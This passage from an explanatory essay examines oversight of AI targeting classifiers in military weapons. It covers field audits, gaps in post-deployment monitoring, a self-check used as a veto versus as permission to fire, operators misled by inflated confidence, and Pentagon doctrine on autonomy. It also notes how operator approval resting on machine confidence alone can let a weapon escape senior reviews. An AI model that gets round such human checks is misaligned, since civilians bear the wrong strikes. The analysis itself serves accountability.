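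Field labels can provide some of that evidence. Suppose investigators check 30 randomly chosen engagements from each new region and call for a review if they find two or more errors. If the true error rate is still 1%, they raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. If it has risen to 10%, they call for a review about 82% of the time. Unlike the aircraft's rejection rate, this test is based on what the weapon actually hit, but it works only if investigators can reach the sites.

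Outside assurance also requires people whose job is to monitor the weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample was small and included surveillance and planning tools, some at an early stage, so it does not show how many weapons in use lack monitoring.

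The office that promotes responsible AI across the department had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to the same audit (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

Companies that supply the AI may discover a fault before the military does. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify a system that personnel depend on. This is understandable, since a supplier that could switch off weapons during a war would be a danger. But a developer who finds a serious fault after delivery then has to persuade officials to act, and someone in the government has to be available to judge the warning.

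### Using the self-check as a veto or as permission

When people have outside evidence about a target, a self-check can still be useful alongside it as a veto that can stop a strike someone else has approved. If the self-check is used as permission instead, a pass is enough for the aircraft to fire.

Suppose a classifier labels 2,000 vehicles "military", but 400 of them are civilian. An operator with separate information, such as a ground observer's report, approves strikes on 90% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. In test conditions, the self-check passes 95% of the military vehicles and 30% of the civilian ones. After a shift, it passes 95% of each group. If the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the self-check's within each group, the wrong strikes are as follows.

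| Who decides | Wrong strikes in test conditions | Wrong strikes after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | 20 of 1,460 (1.4%) | 20 of 1,460 (1.4%) |
| The operator, with the self-check as a veto | 6 of 1,374 (0.4%) | 19 of 1,387 (1.4%) |
| The self-check alone, as permission | 120 of 1,640 (7.3%) | 380 of 1,900 (20%) |

If the self-check fails when used as a veto, the share of wrong strikes only returns to what the operator would have achieved without it. If it fails when used as permission to fire, the share rises to 20%, the same as if the aircraft fired at every vehicle labelled "military". A commander can therefore adopt the veto without a certificate for the self-check, provided that the operator remains as careful as before. Using the self-check as permission requires outside evidence of how many wrong answers it passes in the field.

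A veto also blocks legitimate strikes, in the example 72 of the operator's 1,440 strikes on military vehicles. For a gun defending a ship, a mistaken veto could let through a missile that kills the crew. Under the directive, minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". A veto is therefore easier to justify for an aircraft that can leave and return later than for a gun with seconds to respond.

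### When the operator sees only the machine's confidence

The operator in the table had independent evidence from a ground observer, which an operator who sees only "military, 97%" lacks. That operator cannot tell a tank from a harvester when both produce the same display, however careful they are. An operator who approves everything above 90% makes the same decisions as an automatic threshold at 90%.

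Suppose 1,000 vehicles reach that threshold, but after a shift only 75% of them are military. An operator who approves them all will strike 250 civilian vehicles. An operator who becomes uneasy and rejects half of them at random will strike about 125, but a quarter of the strikes will still hit civilian vehicles.

Independent evidence helps less than it should if the operator takes an inflated confidence at face value. Suppose the display shows 97%, when only 75% of such vehicles are really military. The operator watches the vehicle drive up and down a field in parallel lines, which a civilian vehicle is 20 times as likely to do as a military one. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the operator can turn the probability into odds and divide by 20:

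- Starting from the displayed 97%, the odds that the vehicle is military fall from about 32 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%.
- Starting from the true 75%, they fall from 3 to 1 to 0.15 to 1, a probability of 13%.

The same observation leaves one operator thinking the vehicle is probably military and another almost ready to rule that out. To start from the right figure, an operator needs to know how often the classifier has been right in similar conditions, which only a record of labelled cases can show. A better display might report that the classifier was right in 45 of 60 tests over similar terrain, or that nobody has tested it there.

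The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and training in its limitations under realistic conditions. These measures could make operators more sceptical, but scepticism alone does not help them identify which of two identical displays is wrong. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when it may be inappropriate to delegate a decision, instead of defaulting to a machine's judgment. They can do this much more easily with the original image, a second sensor or a report from the ground.

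Having an operator approve each target can also change which rules apply. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over selecting targets, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews. If the operator's approval depends only on the machine's confidence, a weapon may avoid those reviews even though it makes the same errors as a weapon that fires automatically above a confidence threshold.

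### The argument from speed

Gathering independent evidence about a target takes time, and military planners expect to have less time to do it. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report on the document, quotes the doctrine's prediction that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of such warfare and opponents' progress in AI.

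The doctrine also describes systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. This reverses the safer arrangement in the table, because the machine's output authorizes the action and the person can only veto it. If one person monitors a system that starts 60 actions an hour, that person has an average of one minute to find evidence against each action before it goes ahead.

The Pentagon disputes that it is removing people from these decisions. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the Bloomberg report, the doctrine also tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI results without human control.

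The case for letting a ship's gun fire without approval for each shot is convincing when a missile will arrive in 20 seconds and an operator needs 30 to check what it is. People can still supply most of the assurance in advance by testing the gun and closing the area to other traffic. An aircraft searching for trucks in an unfamiliar valley usually has more time, and people may not have tested it on the trucks there. An opponent's faster weapons are a reason to want that aircraft to decide more quickly, but they do not make its classifier more accurate.

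The pressure to field such weapons is growing. Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in autumn 2026, and by December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Meanwhile, a Senate committee backed detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but the House version mostly instructed the Pentagon to update its directive (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

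People also disagree about what such rules should cover. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which may leave out software that only recommends targets. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would affect testing. Suppose a missile hits the coordinates it receives 99% of the time, but the software that supplies them confuses a farm depot with a vehicle park one time in ten. Tests of the missile alone would show a 1% error rate, even though about one strike in ten would be aimed at the wrong place.
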